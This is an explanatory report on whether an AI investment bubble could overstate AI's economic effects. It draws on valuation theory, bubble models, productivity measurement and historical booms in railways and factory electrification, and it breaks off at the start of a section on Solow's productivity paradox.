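# Could an AI bubble overstate the economic effects of AI? Evidence from markets, productivity data and the Y2K episode

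## What a bubble is and how it can overstate a technology's effects

The AI investment boom is the surge in spending since about 2023 on the data centres, chips and power supplies that run artificial intelligence, along with the rise in the share prices of the companies behind them. The spending is large enough to show up in national growth figures. Y2K was a fault in older computer programs, which stored the year as two digits and so could mistake 2000 for 1900. Organisations paid for years of repairs before the date, and after a fairly quiet New Year, people argued over whether the repairs had worked or the danger had always been small.

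In both cases, people moved a great deal of money because of a belief about computers. Spending on this scale pushes up share prices, growth figures and sales, which observers then cite as evidence for the belief.

### Share prices and fundamental value

A share is a slice of a company's ownership, and its price is what buyers currently pay for it. Its owner can get money from it by collecting the payments the company makes to shareholders, mostly dividends, or by selling it. The share's fundamental value is what all the future payments investors expect from the company are worth today, excluding any money from selling the share. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because a dollar now can be invested in the meantime, so distant payments count for less than near ones. How much less depends on the required return, which is the yearly gain investors demand for holding a share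 this risky.

If the payments grow at the same rate every year, the endless series of them reduces to one line:

price = next year's payment / (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a share will pay $4 next year and investors require a return of 9% a year. If they expect the payments to grow by 5% a year, the share is worth 4 / (0.09 − 0.05), or $100. If they expect 7% growth, it is worth 4 / (0.09 − 0.07), or $200. Either price gives the owner a 9% return if the payments grow as expected. After a year, the owner of the $100 share has $4 in cash and a share worth $105, while the owner of the $200 share has $4 and a share worth $214.

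The company's present business is the same in both cases. Investors expect its growth to be only two percentage points higher, but the price doubles because the formula divides by the gap between the two rates, which has shrunk from four points to two.

*The relation between stock prices, dividend growth and stock returns*, a short note from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, derives the formula from the definition of a return and shows that a higher price today goes with faster growth in payments or with lower returns to shareholders later. If growth stays at 5% in the example and the required return falls from 9% to 7%, the price is again $200. An observer cannot tell from the price alone whether growth rose or the required return fell, and only faster growth relates to what the company will achieve.

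The 7% case needs a caveat. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, caps the growth rate that a valuer may assume forever, because payments that outgrew the economy every year would eventually be larger than the economy. More careful valuations assume some years of fast growth and then a slower rate. OpenStax's *11.2 Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)*, a chapter of a free finance textbook, gives the example of a company whose $14 dividend grows by 13% a year for five years and by 5% a year after that. At a required return of 12%, the share is worth about $291. Even in this valuation, roughly $220, or three-quarters of the value, comes from payments after the fifth year, which nobody can check yet. Many young technology companies pay no dividend, which OpenStax counts as a major limitation of the method. Investors in such a company have to guess when the payments will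 begin as well as how fast they will grow.

### When a high price is a bubble

*Bubbles* (Brunnermeier, 2008), an entry in a standard dictionary of economics, gives the usual definition of a bubble: a price above fundamental value that lasts because owners believe they can resell at a still higher price. For example, an investor who thinks a share is worth $100 but pays $150 because someone will probably buy it for $180 next year is taking part in a bubble. An investor who pays $200 because they expect the company to grow by 7%, and then sees it grow by 5%, may lose just as much, but their mistake was a bad forecast about the company, not about what other buyers would pay.

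In everyday speech, a bubble is a steep rise followed by a crash. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argues against including the crash in the definition. One group of researchers collected steep rises in US industry share prices and found that nearly half did not crash within two years, and that prices on average kept climbing. The paper also points out that a price can be too high without having risen quickly. Not all economists accept the definition of a bubble as a price above fundamental value. The survey *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025) documents many definitions of both "bubble" and "fundamental value", and notes that writers often assert there is only one.

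The larger difficulty is practical, because nobody can observe fundamental value. A house's fundamental value depends on the rents that tenants will pay in 20, 50 or 100 years, and *Why Bubbles Occur* calls working this out "often difficult, if not downright impossible". For a new technology there is less evidence to use. The economist Paul Krugman thinks that AI share prices rose above their fundamental value, but in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026) he admits that he is less sure of this than he was about the American housing bubble twenty years earlier, because AI is so new.

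### Output and productivity

Share prices concern what owners receive. The broadest measure of what the whole economy receives is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services that a country produces. *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, a glossary entry from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US figure, divides it into household consumption, private investment, government spending, and exports minus imports.

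Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2019) treats these purchases as investment in its handbook of methods, so the spending enters GDP when the company buys the assets, whatever use it makes of them later.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. People usually have this figure in mind when they ask whether a technology makes an economy richer, but it can rise simply because workers have more equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates this with three firms that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people with hand tools, who dig a mile a day. Bob employs two people with an excavator, who also dig a mile a day, so his labour productivity is five times Alice's. But the excavator costs as much as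 eight more workers, so Alice and Bob are equally efficient when all inputs are counted. Carlos also has two people and an excavator, but they dig a mile and a half a day.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the measure on which Alice and Bob tie and Carlos comes out ahead. Its growth is the growth in output that more labour or more capital does not explain. The agency's handbook page, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, sets out how the two measures fit together. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the relation is roughly:

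growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked)

Suppose capital's share is one third and companies increase their equipment per hour worked by 3%. Labour productivity then rises by 1% even if TFP doesn't change. An investment boom can therefore raise labour productivity through its size alone, provided the equipment produces something. Idle equipment lowers TFP, because the agency estimates capital from past purchases less wear and so counts an empty data centre as an input even though it produces nothing.

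A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through most of the economy and delivers its full gains only after firms reorganise around it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, list three marks of such a technology: wide adoption, knock-on inventions, and continual improvement of the core technology, which starts the cycle again. An ordinary invention raises productivity growth only until everyone who wants it has it, while a general-purpose technology does so for much longer. They find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) belongs in this class. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reached a similar view but warned that the gains may not come at once. If that is right, weak productivity figures early in the boom would be poor evidence against large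 gains from AI, though they would not be evidence for them either.

### Three questions that people run together

People debating whether there is an AI bubble often confuse three separate questions: whether AI is useful, whether it raises output, and whether investors earn a return.

Ten companies might each spend a fortune developing software that saves a bookkeeper an hour a day. The software would be useful, and it would raise output if bookkeeping firms used the saved time to take on more clients, but not if there were no more clients to be had and bookkeepers worked the same hours as before. The ten near-identical products would compete on price until each sold for little more than it cost to run, so none of the companies would recover what it spent. Shareholders would lose heavily even if output rose, and the benefit would go to bookkeeping firms and their clients.

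*5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows*, from the investment research firm Morningstar, points out that today's valuations would be very hard to justify if AI turned out to have no lasting economic effect. The absence of an effect would therefore imply a bubble, but a bubble would not imply that AI has no lasting effect. In a conversation that Krugman (2026) published as *bubbel trubbel*, the economist Jared Bernstein calls AI "probably a bubble" and also a likely source of significant productivity gains.

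An AI model can also improve without raising productivity. Baily and colleagues distinguish a model's score on a benchmark test from its economic performance, and point out that labour productivity rises only when people can accomplish more without a matching rise in the cost of inputs. A model that performs twice as well but costs twice as much does not make anyone more productive in this sense.

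### How a boom overstates the effects

Most of the overstatement comes from answering one of these questions with evidence about another, or with evidence that the boom itself produced. This can happen in four main ways.

Share prices, which people read as forecasts, can rise even when investors don't expect companies to do better. A share may go from $100 to $200 because investors expect the company to do far better, but also because they come to accept a lower return or count on selling to someone more excited than themselves. Even a sound forecast of profits only covers what shareholders will get, and a company can increase its profits by taking business from its rivals while the economy produces exactly what it did before.

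Commentators can also easily count the building work as an effect of the technology. Say a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, including $6 billion of imported chips. The investment adds $10 billion to GDP and the imports subtract $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion even if no customer ever uses the centre. If the company builds an identical centre the next year, GDP stays at the higher level but growth gets no further boost, and when the company stops building, growth falls. Morningstar separates AI's present boost to demand from a later boost to what the economy can supply, which will arrive only with higher productivity growth. It adds that tighter monetary policy may cancel the demand effect, in which case the main result of the building is higher interest rates.

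Even sales can overstate demand during a boom, because customers may be spending investors' money. If a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a start-up and the start-up spends it on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker records $1 billion of revenue, though no one outside the two companies has yet paid for anything. This is called circular financing. It need not be dishonest, since the chips are real and may prove worth the price. A looser version, in which a start-up that lives on investors' money buys AI services from another company, is probably harder to spot. In both cases, the revenue reflects what investors hope for, and becomes evidence of the product's worth only once customers keep buying it out of their own earnings.

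Finally, many of the people who report gains from AI have a stake in them. They include the companies that sell it and the managers who persuaded their boards to buy it and must say a year later whether it worked. Their reports can be biased even if no one lies. A manager may remember the hours the software saved on first drafts but forget the hours colleagues spent correcting them, and sellers publish the stories of customers who did well. The gains may still be real, but these biases are a reason to give more weight to records and controlled comparisons than to anyone's impression.

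These distortions can reinforce each other. A high share price lets a company raise money cheaply, and the company can spend that money on buildings or lend it to customers, whose orders then seem to justify the price. *Why Bubbles Occur* notes that a price above fundamental value can encourage the creation of assets that cost more than they are worth to society. When share prices, growth figures and sales all rise together, they are weaker evidence of a technology's effects than they seem, because they are not independent of each other.

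After a crash, the same processes reverse and can lead people to understate the technology's effects. Building stops, which lowers growth. Customers who depended on investors' money disappear, and managers who boasted about their AI projects stop talking about them. All of this can happen without any change in what the software can do. In the worked example, investors who lower their growth forecast from 7% back to 5% cut the price from $200 to $100, even though the company's payments are still growing by 5% a year. AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an old fear behind the swings, that AI would not earn enough profit to justify the investment. That fear is about investors' returns, and it could prove correct even if the bookkeepers keep saving an hour a day.

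## Theory: why share prices can outrun what a technology delivers

Economists have found several ways for share prices to run ahead of a technology and then drop, and in some of them everyone behaves sensibly throughout. A fall in AI shares like the one in November 2026 therefore does not prove that the earlier buyers were foolish. The theories differ on whether the prices were ever too high, but in all of them a price is a poor guide to how much growth investors expect.

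### Uncertainty can raise a price

Uncertainty about growth can raise a share's price even when average expected growth stays the same. The share in the earlier example will pay $4 next year, and investors require a return of 9%. If they are certain that its payments will grow by 5% a year, it is worth $100. If they instead think 3% and 7% growth equally likely, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth about $67 in the bad case and $200 in the good one, or about $133 on average. The price is a third higher because two extra percentage points of growth add $100 to the value, while two fewer remove only $33.

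Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, applied this idea to the Nasdaq, the American exchange where many technology companies trade. Its main index peaked in March 2000. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004), they give the example of a share that costs 50 times next year's dividend when investors require a 20% return. If investors know how fast dividends will grow, the rate must be 18% a year forever to justify that price. If they are unsure, the possible rates need to average only about 13%.

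The example depends heavily on its extreme values. Its growth rates range from about 6% to 19.99%, and at the top of that range the share would be worth more than 7,000 times its dividend. Pástor and Veronesi's full model is more careful because it allows for competitors who eliminate a company's unusual profits. They used it to calculate how uncertain investors must have been to justify the peak prices, and judged the result plausible because that much uncertainty would also make prices about as volatile as they were. They claim only that the prices can be explained without assuming investors in the late 1990s were irrational, not that those investors were fully rational.

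By the same arithmetic, a modest change of opinion about growth can cause a large swing in a share's price. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of a share with a $1 dividend and a required return of 10%. If growth rates of 1% and 9% are equally likely, the share is worth $55.56. If the odds move to 60–40 in favour of the low rate, its value falls by 16% to $46.67.

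An observer who treats such a price as a forecast will overestimate the growth investors expect. Someone who sees the $133 share and assumes that investors are sure of its growth will calculate a growth rate of 6%, when investors expect 5% on average. If investors later narrow the possibilities to 4% and 6%, the price drops to about $107, although the average forecast hasn't changed.

### How prices could fall while the technology succeeds

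Pástor and Veronesi (2009) go further in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, arguing that the shares of innovative companies can soar and then crash even when investors make no mistakes and the technology changes the whole economy.

The model starts with an invention that is as likely to lower productivity as to raise it. Switching the whole economy to it at once would be too risky because the switch is expensive and irreversible. A small trial costs almost nothing and could yield valuable information, so a few companies try the technology while the rest wait. At this stage, the probability of wide adoption is only about 2% in the model's simulations.

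Investors hardly worry about the risk that one experimental company will fail, because they can diversify it away by spreading their money across many companies. Someone who divides their money equally among a hundred companies loses at most 1% of it if the experimental one goes bust, so they don't demand a higher return for bearing that risk.

When the trials go well, investors expect larger profits from the companies that use the technology, and those companies' shares climb. But good results also raise the odds that banks, hospitals and factories will all adopt it. Once they do, a disappointment would hurt all hundred shares together, so spreading money across them no longer protects investors. Investors start to demand a higher return, which lowers prices.

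The constant-growth formula illustrates how the two forces combine. Suppose good news raises expected growth from 5% to 6.5% while the required return stays at 9%. The price of the share rises from $100 to $160. More good news then raises expected growth to 7%, but it also makes wide adoption look likely, which raises the required return to 12%. The price falls to 4 / (0.12 − 0.07), or $80, which is half its peak even though all the news about the technology was good.

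In simulations that Pástor and Veronesi set up to resemble the fast spread of the internet, the market value of innovative companies rises fivefold on average and then falls by half. The value of old-economy companies rises and falls much less. Lower share prices in this model don't mean that people are worse off, because people adopt the technology expecting it to make them richer, even though adoption lowers the value of their shares.

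Investors in the model never expect the crash. Most inventions fail to spread, and across all 50,000 simulations shareholders earn on average exactly the return they required. The boom and bust appears only when one selects the few simulations in which the technology spread. Historians of railways or the internet make the same selection, because they already know which inventions mattered.

"Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices" finds some support for its theory in the data. In 1997 the Nasdaq tended to move one for one with older companies' shares, but by mid-2002 it moved twice as much, which fits a risk that investors could no longer diversify away. US productivity growth also picked up after 2002. The paper finds a similar pattern in American railway shares, which fell by 58% between 1853 and 1857 while other shares fell by 34%. However, it places the internet's wide adoption in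 2002 largely because share prices hit bottom and market risk peaked that year. This weakens the support, since the prices help to set the date they are supposed to match.

The model also leaves out investment. It assumes that trials cost almost nothing, so it cannot explain why companies in the 1990s laid vast amounts of optical fibre that went unused for years. Pástor and Veronesi accept that irrational investors may partly explain this.

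### The trouble with the deadline

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the original code and found a more serious problem: the crash depends on a simplification. In the main version of the model, the economy gets a single chance to adopt the technology, on a date fixed in advance.

Suppose the deadline is next month and the evidence is just short of what adoption requires. One more good result changes the outlook from no adoption to immediate adoption. Investors face all the extra risk at once, and prices fall. Without a deadline, each good result brings adoption a little closer and raises the required return slightly, but the better profits outweigh that increase and prices keep rising.

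Pástor and Veronesi had tested a version without a fixed date and reported that it behaved much the same. They looked at the ratio of share prices to book value, which is the value of a company's assets in its accounts minus its debts. That ratio does rise and fall. Gutierrez and Ready show that it falls because investors expect the companies' unusually high productivity to return to normal. Book values grow faster than the ratio shrinks, so share prices never drop. Gutierrez and Ready could produce a crash in the version without a fixed date only with settings they consider implausible.

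They also checked what happened to profits. If the theory is right, innovative companies' profits should keep rising while their share prices collapse. In the dot-com crash, profits relative to book value fell along with prices. From October 2022 to December 2025, AI companies' profits and share prices rose together, although the theory implies that AI was already spreading fast enough for good news to start lowering prices. This last comparison is rough, because nobody can measure the odds of wide adoption precisely. Still, the objection to the deadline looks strong, and it makes the 2009 theory a doubtful guide to how an AI boom would end. The earlier point about uncertainty still holds, because it doesn't depend on when the technology is adopted.

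### Disagreement and the option to resell

Other economists think prices in a boom really are too high. Many of their theories begin with short selling, in which an investor bets against a share by borrowing it, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. This can be costly and risky, since there is no limit to the loss if the price keeps rising. Short selling a start-up whose shares don't trade on an exchange is close to impossible.

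Suppose half of all investors think a share is worth $130 and the other half think $70. If the pessimists can't sell short, they can only stay away, and the optimists bid the price up towards $130, well above the average opinion of $100. Edward Miller made this argument in 1977, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) counts it among the classic explanations of how optimists can set prices. The argument probably applies better to private AI companies than to the big listed ones, which investors can short fairly easily.

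Miller's buyers believe that a share is worth what they pay, but buyers may also knowingly pay more than that. Scheinkman and Xiong (2003), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, model overconfident investors who each trust their own information too much and keep changing their minds about a share. Buyers in this model pay more than they think the share is worth because they may later be able to sell it to someone who has become more optimistic.

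For example, Ann thinks a share is worth $100 and doesn't expect to change her mind. She thinks other investors are equally likely to value it at $80 or $120 next year. If they value it at $120, she will sell to them, and if they value it at $80, she will keep a share she still values at $100. Leaving aside dividends and interest, the share is worth $110 to her today, even though she expects the others to be right on average. The other investors can reason in the same way about Ann. Scheinkman and Xiong find that small differences of opinion are enough to produce a significant bubble.

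*Understanding Speculative Bubbles* (Werner, 2026) defines a speculative bubble as a price higher than any trader would pay if they had to keep the asset forever. By this definition the $130 share is not a bubble, because the optimists would pay that much to keep it forever, but a price of $110 is one if nobody would pay more than $100 on those terms. Both prices overstate what the average investor expects of the company.

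### Why informed traders may not stop it

One objection is that professional investors should notice a bubble and sell until it disappears. According to the lecture notes *Bubbles and Crashes* (Levin, 2006), people who believe that markets are efficient usually reply that rational traders will push prices back to fundamental value even if other traders are irrational.

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains why informed traders might not sell a share they know is overpriced. A fund manager may know that a $150 share is worth $100, but her fund is too small to bring the price down alone, and she can't tell how many other managers have noticed or when they will act. If she sells now and the share climbs to $180, she misses the gain and her clients may leave, but if she waits too long, she loses money in the crash. Brunnermeier calls this a timing game in his lecture slides.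 Every trader in it knows that the price will collapse, and only the first to sell will get the old price, but holding the share is profitable until then. So a bubble can last a long time even when informed traders could easily burst it by selling together.

Investors lack a signal to sell together, and almost any prominent piece of news can provide one. Abreu and Brunnermeier conclude that news can move prices far more than its content justifies, because it gets everyone to sell at the same time. A disappointing earnings report from one chipmaker might wipe out a large part of the AI sector's value while containing very little information about AI. In that case, the size of the crash would be no better a measure of the technology than the size of the boom was.

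### Can anyone spot a bubble in advance?

Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with efficient markets, doubts that the word "bubble" means much. Fight Finance's *Asset Bubbles*, a set of teaching slides, quotes him from 2010: "I think most bubbles are twenty-twenty hindsight." He argues that after any crash, people can always find someone who had warned that prices were too high. In a 2013 interview with WNIN, an American public radio station, he complained that the media then celebrate that person without checking their other predictions to see whether they were just lucky. His obvious target was Robert Shiller, who shared that year's Nobel prize with him and is famous for predicting both the dot-com and housing crashes. Fama said he would be convinced if Shiller got the next ten right, which Shiller thought he could probably do if he lived long enough.

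Fama also argues that to show a share is overpriced, an economist needs a model of what it should cost, and that model may be wrong. For example, an analyst who puts 5% growth into the formula and ignores uncertainty will wrongly conclude that the $133 share is a third too expensive. Wang and Chen accept that their own assessment of AI shares cannot avoid this problem.

Fama's main evidence against bubbles is that nobody can reliably predict when prices will fall. Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, replies that this doesn't rule out bubbles, because some kinds would leave no predictable pattern in returns. Suppose a share trades at $150, which is $50 above its fundamental value, and each year there is a 10% chance that the excess vanishes. Investors who require a 9% return will hold the share if an excess that survives the first year grows to about $60.56, because a 90% chance of $60.56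 is worth $54.50 on average, 9% more than $50. The average return is then normal, so a researcher looking for predictable losses would find none, even though a third of the $150 price rests only on the hope of reselling.

Wang and Chen cite research by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, who found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely, though it doesn't necessarily mean lower average returns. This finding is more useful for judging the technology than for making money by shorting AI companies, because judging the technology doesn't require knowing when a crash will come. Fama's objection also applies to using high share prices as evidence of the technology's value, because if economists can't show that a price is too high, they can't show that it is right either.

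### The August 2026 warning from the ECB Blog

*The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), a blog post by five economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), combines the two families of theory above. It argues that both give reason to expect AI shares to fall, whether or not speculation has driven them up. The post doesn't build a new model, and it gives the economists' own views, not the bank's. News outlets reported on it on 17 August 2026.

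Andersson and colleagues give two explanations for the rise in AI share prices. In the first, rational investors have bid up companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia, whose share price had risen 20-fold since 2022, because the possible gains are enormous and shareholders can lose only the money they put in. As AI spreads, its risks reach the whole economy, investors demand a higher return, and prices fall. This is Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 theory. In the second, overconfident investors have pushed prices above fundamental value, and prices may fall more sharply when that confidence fades. Andersson and colleagues conclude that a correction is likely in either case, but that nobody can know when it will come and prices could rise much further first.

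Some coverage went further than the post. Randall (2026), in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?*, reported that the spread of AI would "almost certainly" bring prices down, but the post allows that profits might grow fast enough to prevent a fall.

Even the milder claim is hard to defend if investors are rational. If they knew that wide adoption would lower share prices, they would already pay less today. The investors in Pástor and Veronesi's model never expect a crash, and the pattern appears only in hindsight, among technologies that succeeded. Past booms in railways, electricity and the internet can't settle the matter, because they were also picked after those technologies had succeeded. Gutierrez and Ready's criticism came out five months before the post, which doesn't address it. The half of the argument that assumes overconfidence is easier to defend, but it needs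 evidence that investors are overconfident.

The warning that a correction could be severe is more convincing and rests on different evidence. Andersson and colleagues calculate that euro area households hold about €440 billion in American technology shares, mostly through funds, and often without realising how concentrated their savings are. If prices fall, for whatever reason, and savers withdraw their money, the funds have to sell, which lowers prices further. Governments and central banks also have less room to limit the damage than they had after the dot-com crash.

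A correction would not necessarily make technology a bad long-term investment. American technology shares returned 14.1% a year over the past 29 years, a period that includes the dot-com crash, while the whole US market returned 10.0%. These figures come from Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of a yearbook of investment returns.

### How little of the benefit innovators keep

Even if share prices were perfect forecasts of profits, they would leave out the benefits that go to customers, as with the bookkeeping software. Innovators keep more of the value they create in some industries than in others. A drug company with a strong patent may keep a lot of it. Better weather forecasting benefits almost everyone, but hardly anyone can charge for it because the knowledge is public.

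The economist William Nordhaus tried to measure how much of an innovation's value the innovator typically keeps. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how he checked whether new technology led mainly to higher profits or to lower prices. If innovators kept most of the gains, profits would rise with productivity and prices would fall very little. Using data on American businesses outside farming since the Second World War, he estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the benefit in the first year, and that this profit then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire and rivals copy or improve on the idea. Over the life of an innovation, they end up with about 2.2% of its value.

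An inventor who captures 7% of an invention's benefits in the first year can end up with only about 2% of their total present value. Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year forever, and the inventor earns $7 in the first year, with profits falling 20% each year after that. At a required return of 9%, the constant-growth formula gives a present value of 7 / (0.09 + 0.20), or about $24, for the inventor's profits and 100 / 0.09, or about $1,111, for society's savings, so the inventor's share is 2.2%.

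The figure is consistent with overall corporate profits, though it seems very low for an economy full of rich technology companies. Over the previous forty years, American companies outside finance had earned an average after-tax profit of 5.9% a year on their capital. That was close to what the capital cost them, which leaves little room for large rewards to innovation.

Nordhaus then applied his estimate to the dot-com boom, supposing that productivity growth in computing, software and telecommunications had jumped from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. If innovators kept 90% of the benefit, their companies would have gained about $6 trillion in value, close to what those shares actually gained by 2000. With his own estimates of how much innovators keep, the gain would have been only $400 billion. So investors could have been right about the internet's effect on productivity and still have pushed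 up share values fifteen times as much as that effect justified.

AI companies may keep a larger share of the gains from their technology than the historical average. Nordhaus's data end in 2001, before search engines and social networks showed how much profit a dominant platform can keep, and few companies can afford to build the largest AI models. But NBER notes that information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, which tends to erode profits in this kind of industry. Pástor and Veronesi similarly assumed in one version of their 2009 model that workers eventually receive all the productivity gains.

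A growth forecast based on AI share prices depends almost entirely on the fraction of AI's benefits that its makers are assumed to keep. Suppose investors correctly expect AI to bring its makers an extra $1 trillion in profits, in today's money. If the makers keep half of the benefit they create, AI is worth $2 trillion to society. If they keep 2.2%, it is worth about $45 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. If they earn the money by taking customers from other companies without producing anything better or cheaper, AI may be worth nothing to society.

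## Past investment booms: railways, electricity and the internet

British railway investors in the 1840s and American internet investors in the late 1990s lost large sums on technologies that worked. American factories bought electric motors for more than thirty years before the motors raised productivity much. This section compares what promoters promised in each case, what happened to prices and investment, when productivity rose, and who earned a return.

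### The British railway boom of the 1840s

Railway companies needed Parliament's approval for each new line so that they could force landowners to sell. Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, counts 91 miles of line approved in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, has also studied the growth of internet traffic.

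Promoters told investors that a new railway line would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and take in about £2,000 a mile each year, a tenth of its cost. According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), most new lines cost 50 to 100% more than promised and took in only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile a year. A line that cost £35,000 a mile and took in £1,250 would bring in less than 4% of its cost each year, before the company paid for coal or wages.

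The errors in forecasting cost and revenue compounded each other. The promoters of the East Anglian Railway expected to spend £8,786 a mile and earn 7.7% a year on that investment. The line cost £18,342 a mile, and in 1855, years after it opened, its revenue was only £687 a mile instead of the forecast £1,070. If the share of revenue left as profit matched the promoters' forecast, the return was about 2.4%.

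An index of railway share prices fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë owned shares that first sold for £50, climbed to £120 and had fallen to £20 by then.

Railway construction continued long after share prices began to fall. Spending on it peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's budget was about £50 million, and was still higher in 1850 than in any year before 1845. Shareholders had lost their enthusiasm, but work continued because a finished line would earn at least a small return, while a half-finished one would earn nothing. The construction of 1847 was therefore a sign of how confident investors had been about two years earlier.

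Fraud was common, and the most famous railway magnate, George Hudson, stole from his shareholders. But Odlyzko thinks that false accounts mostly hid the poor returns for a while rather than causing them. Companies had tripled the length of the network, and there was not enough traffic to fill it. He argues that investors had reliable figures that should have warned them, but many relied on much worse ones. His *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* quotes an old account of a "traffic taker", who estimated demand for a planned line. The man counted the sheep at a country fair, assumed that as many would travel every day of the year, and doubled or trebled the answer to allow for growth. He concluded that the line would pay 15% from sheep alone.

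A smaller railway boom in the mid-1830s had made investors less careful. It had also collapsed, but its lines opened within a few years and made money, so people decided that the sceptics had been wrong. Odlyzko traces the delusions of the 1840s to this belief. People who now dismiss warnings about AI because the internet recovered from its crash reason in much the same way.

The railway crash has also been used to test Pástor and Veronesi's theory that share prices fall once a technology spreads so widely that investors can no longer diversify away its risk. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, built a daily index of British railway shares from 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence for the theory. Some economic historians doubt that there was a bubble in the strict sense, arguing that even at the peak, railway shares were not significantly more expensive than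 other shares after allowing for dividends, growth and risk. If they are right, buyers paid a reasonable price for the growth they expected, but that growth did not arrive. On either account, investors were too optimistic about railways.

Britain as a whole did better out of the railway boom than railway shareholders did. Multiplying Odlyzko's figures for revenue per mile by the miles in service gives total revenue of about £7 million in 1844 and £15 million in 1851. Investors lost money because revenue per mile fell by a third, but customers' total spending on rail travel and freight roughly doubled. Revenue is only a rough guide to the benefit, because it leaves out the time passengers saved and includes business taken from coaches and canals.

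In 1855 the *Economist* called the railways an honour to the country but "great failures" commercially. Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the boom benefited the British economy as a whole. Odlyzko (2016) accepts that the network was wasteful, but suspects that central planners would have done worse, because hardly anyone in the 1840s understood how railways affected economic growth.

### Why electricity took so long to help factories

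Salesmen of electric motors promised factory owners savings of 20 to 60% on their coal bills. Fuel was such a small expense that even a 60% saving would have cut the cost of making goods by less than 2%. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Warren Devine (1983) describes how manufacturers gradually discovered a much larger benefit that the early salesmen hadn't promised.

A typical steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, even if the work called for a different order. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

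Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Early adopters usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts and belts.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft, so that they could switch off the groups they weren't using. The last step was to give every machine its own motor and remove the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and use lighter buildings, because the roof no longer had to support tons of shafting. Many manufacturers reported 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

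Factories took decades to switch to electric motors, which provided less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. Between 1899 and 1919, American manufacturers tripled the capital they used but only slightly more than doubled their output. In the next ten years, they increased output by 64% with 8% more capital and 5% fewer hours of work. Output per hour rose by 72% in that decade, compared with 12% in the one before.

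Much of the earlier investment had nothing to do with electricity. Still, factories added equipment fastest in the years when electricity did least for productivity, so the pace of investment was a poor guide to the technology's effect on productivity at the time.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find the same break in total factor productivity, which grew in American manufacturing by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

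They give two main reasons for the delay. Factories built for steam still worked, so it seldom paid to replace them early, and electricity from large power stations became cheap only after about 1914. But they don't attribute all of the productivity growth of the 1920s to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages relative to other prices were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years before. These changes gave employers strong reasons to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer, which probably raised productivity too.

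Records of individual factories help to separate these causes. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Factories that were already productive may have been more likely to buy motors, which would exaggerate the benefits of electricity, so the study follows the same textile mills over time. It finds large gains from electricity and points to a lack of finance and infrastructure as reasons many manufacturers didn't switch. National productivity figures may therefore have looked weak partly because few factories had adopted electricity, rather than because adopters gained little.

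These studies look at factories rather than shareholders. Much of the money for power stations came through holding companies that each controlled many local utilities. The best-known group, Samuel Insull's, collapsed in 1932 and wiped out the savings of many small investors. It had borrowed heavily before the Depression, so its failure is poor evidence about the value of electricity.

### Solow's remark and the productivity paradox

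In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for decades, but productivity growth had been weak since the early 1970s. It then slowed further, with output per hour rising only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, more than two percentage points below its pace in the 1950s and 1960s. Widespread use of a technology with little gain in measured productivity became known as the productivity paradox.

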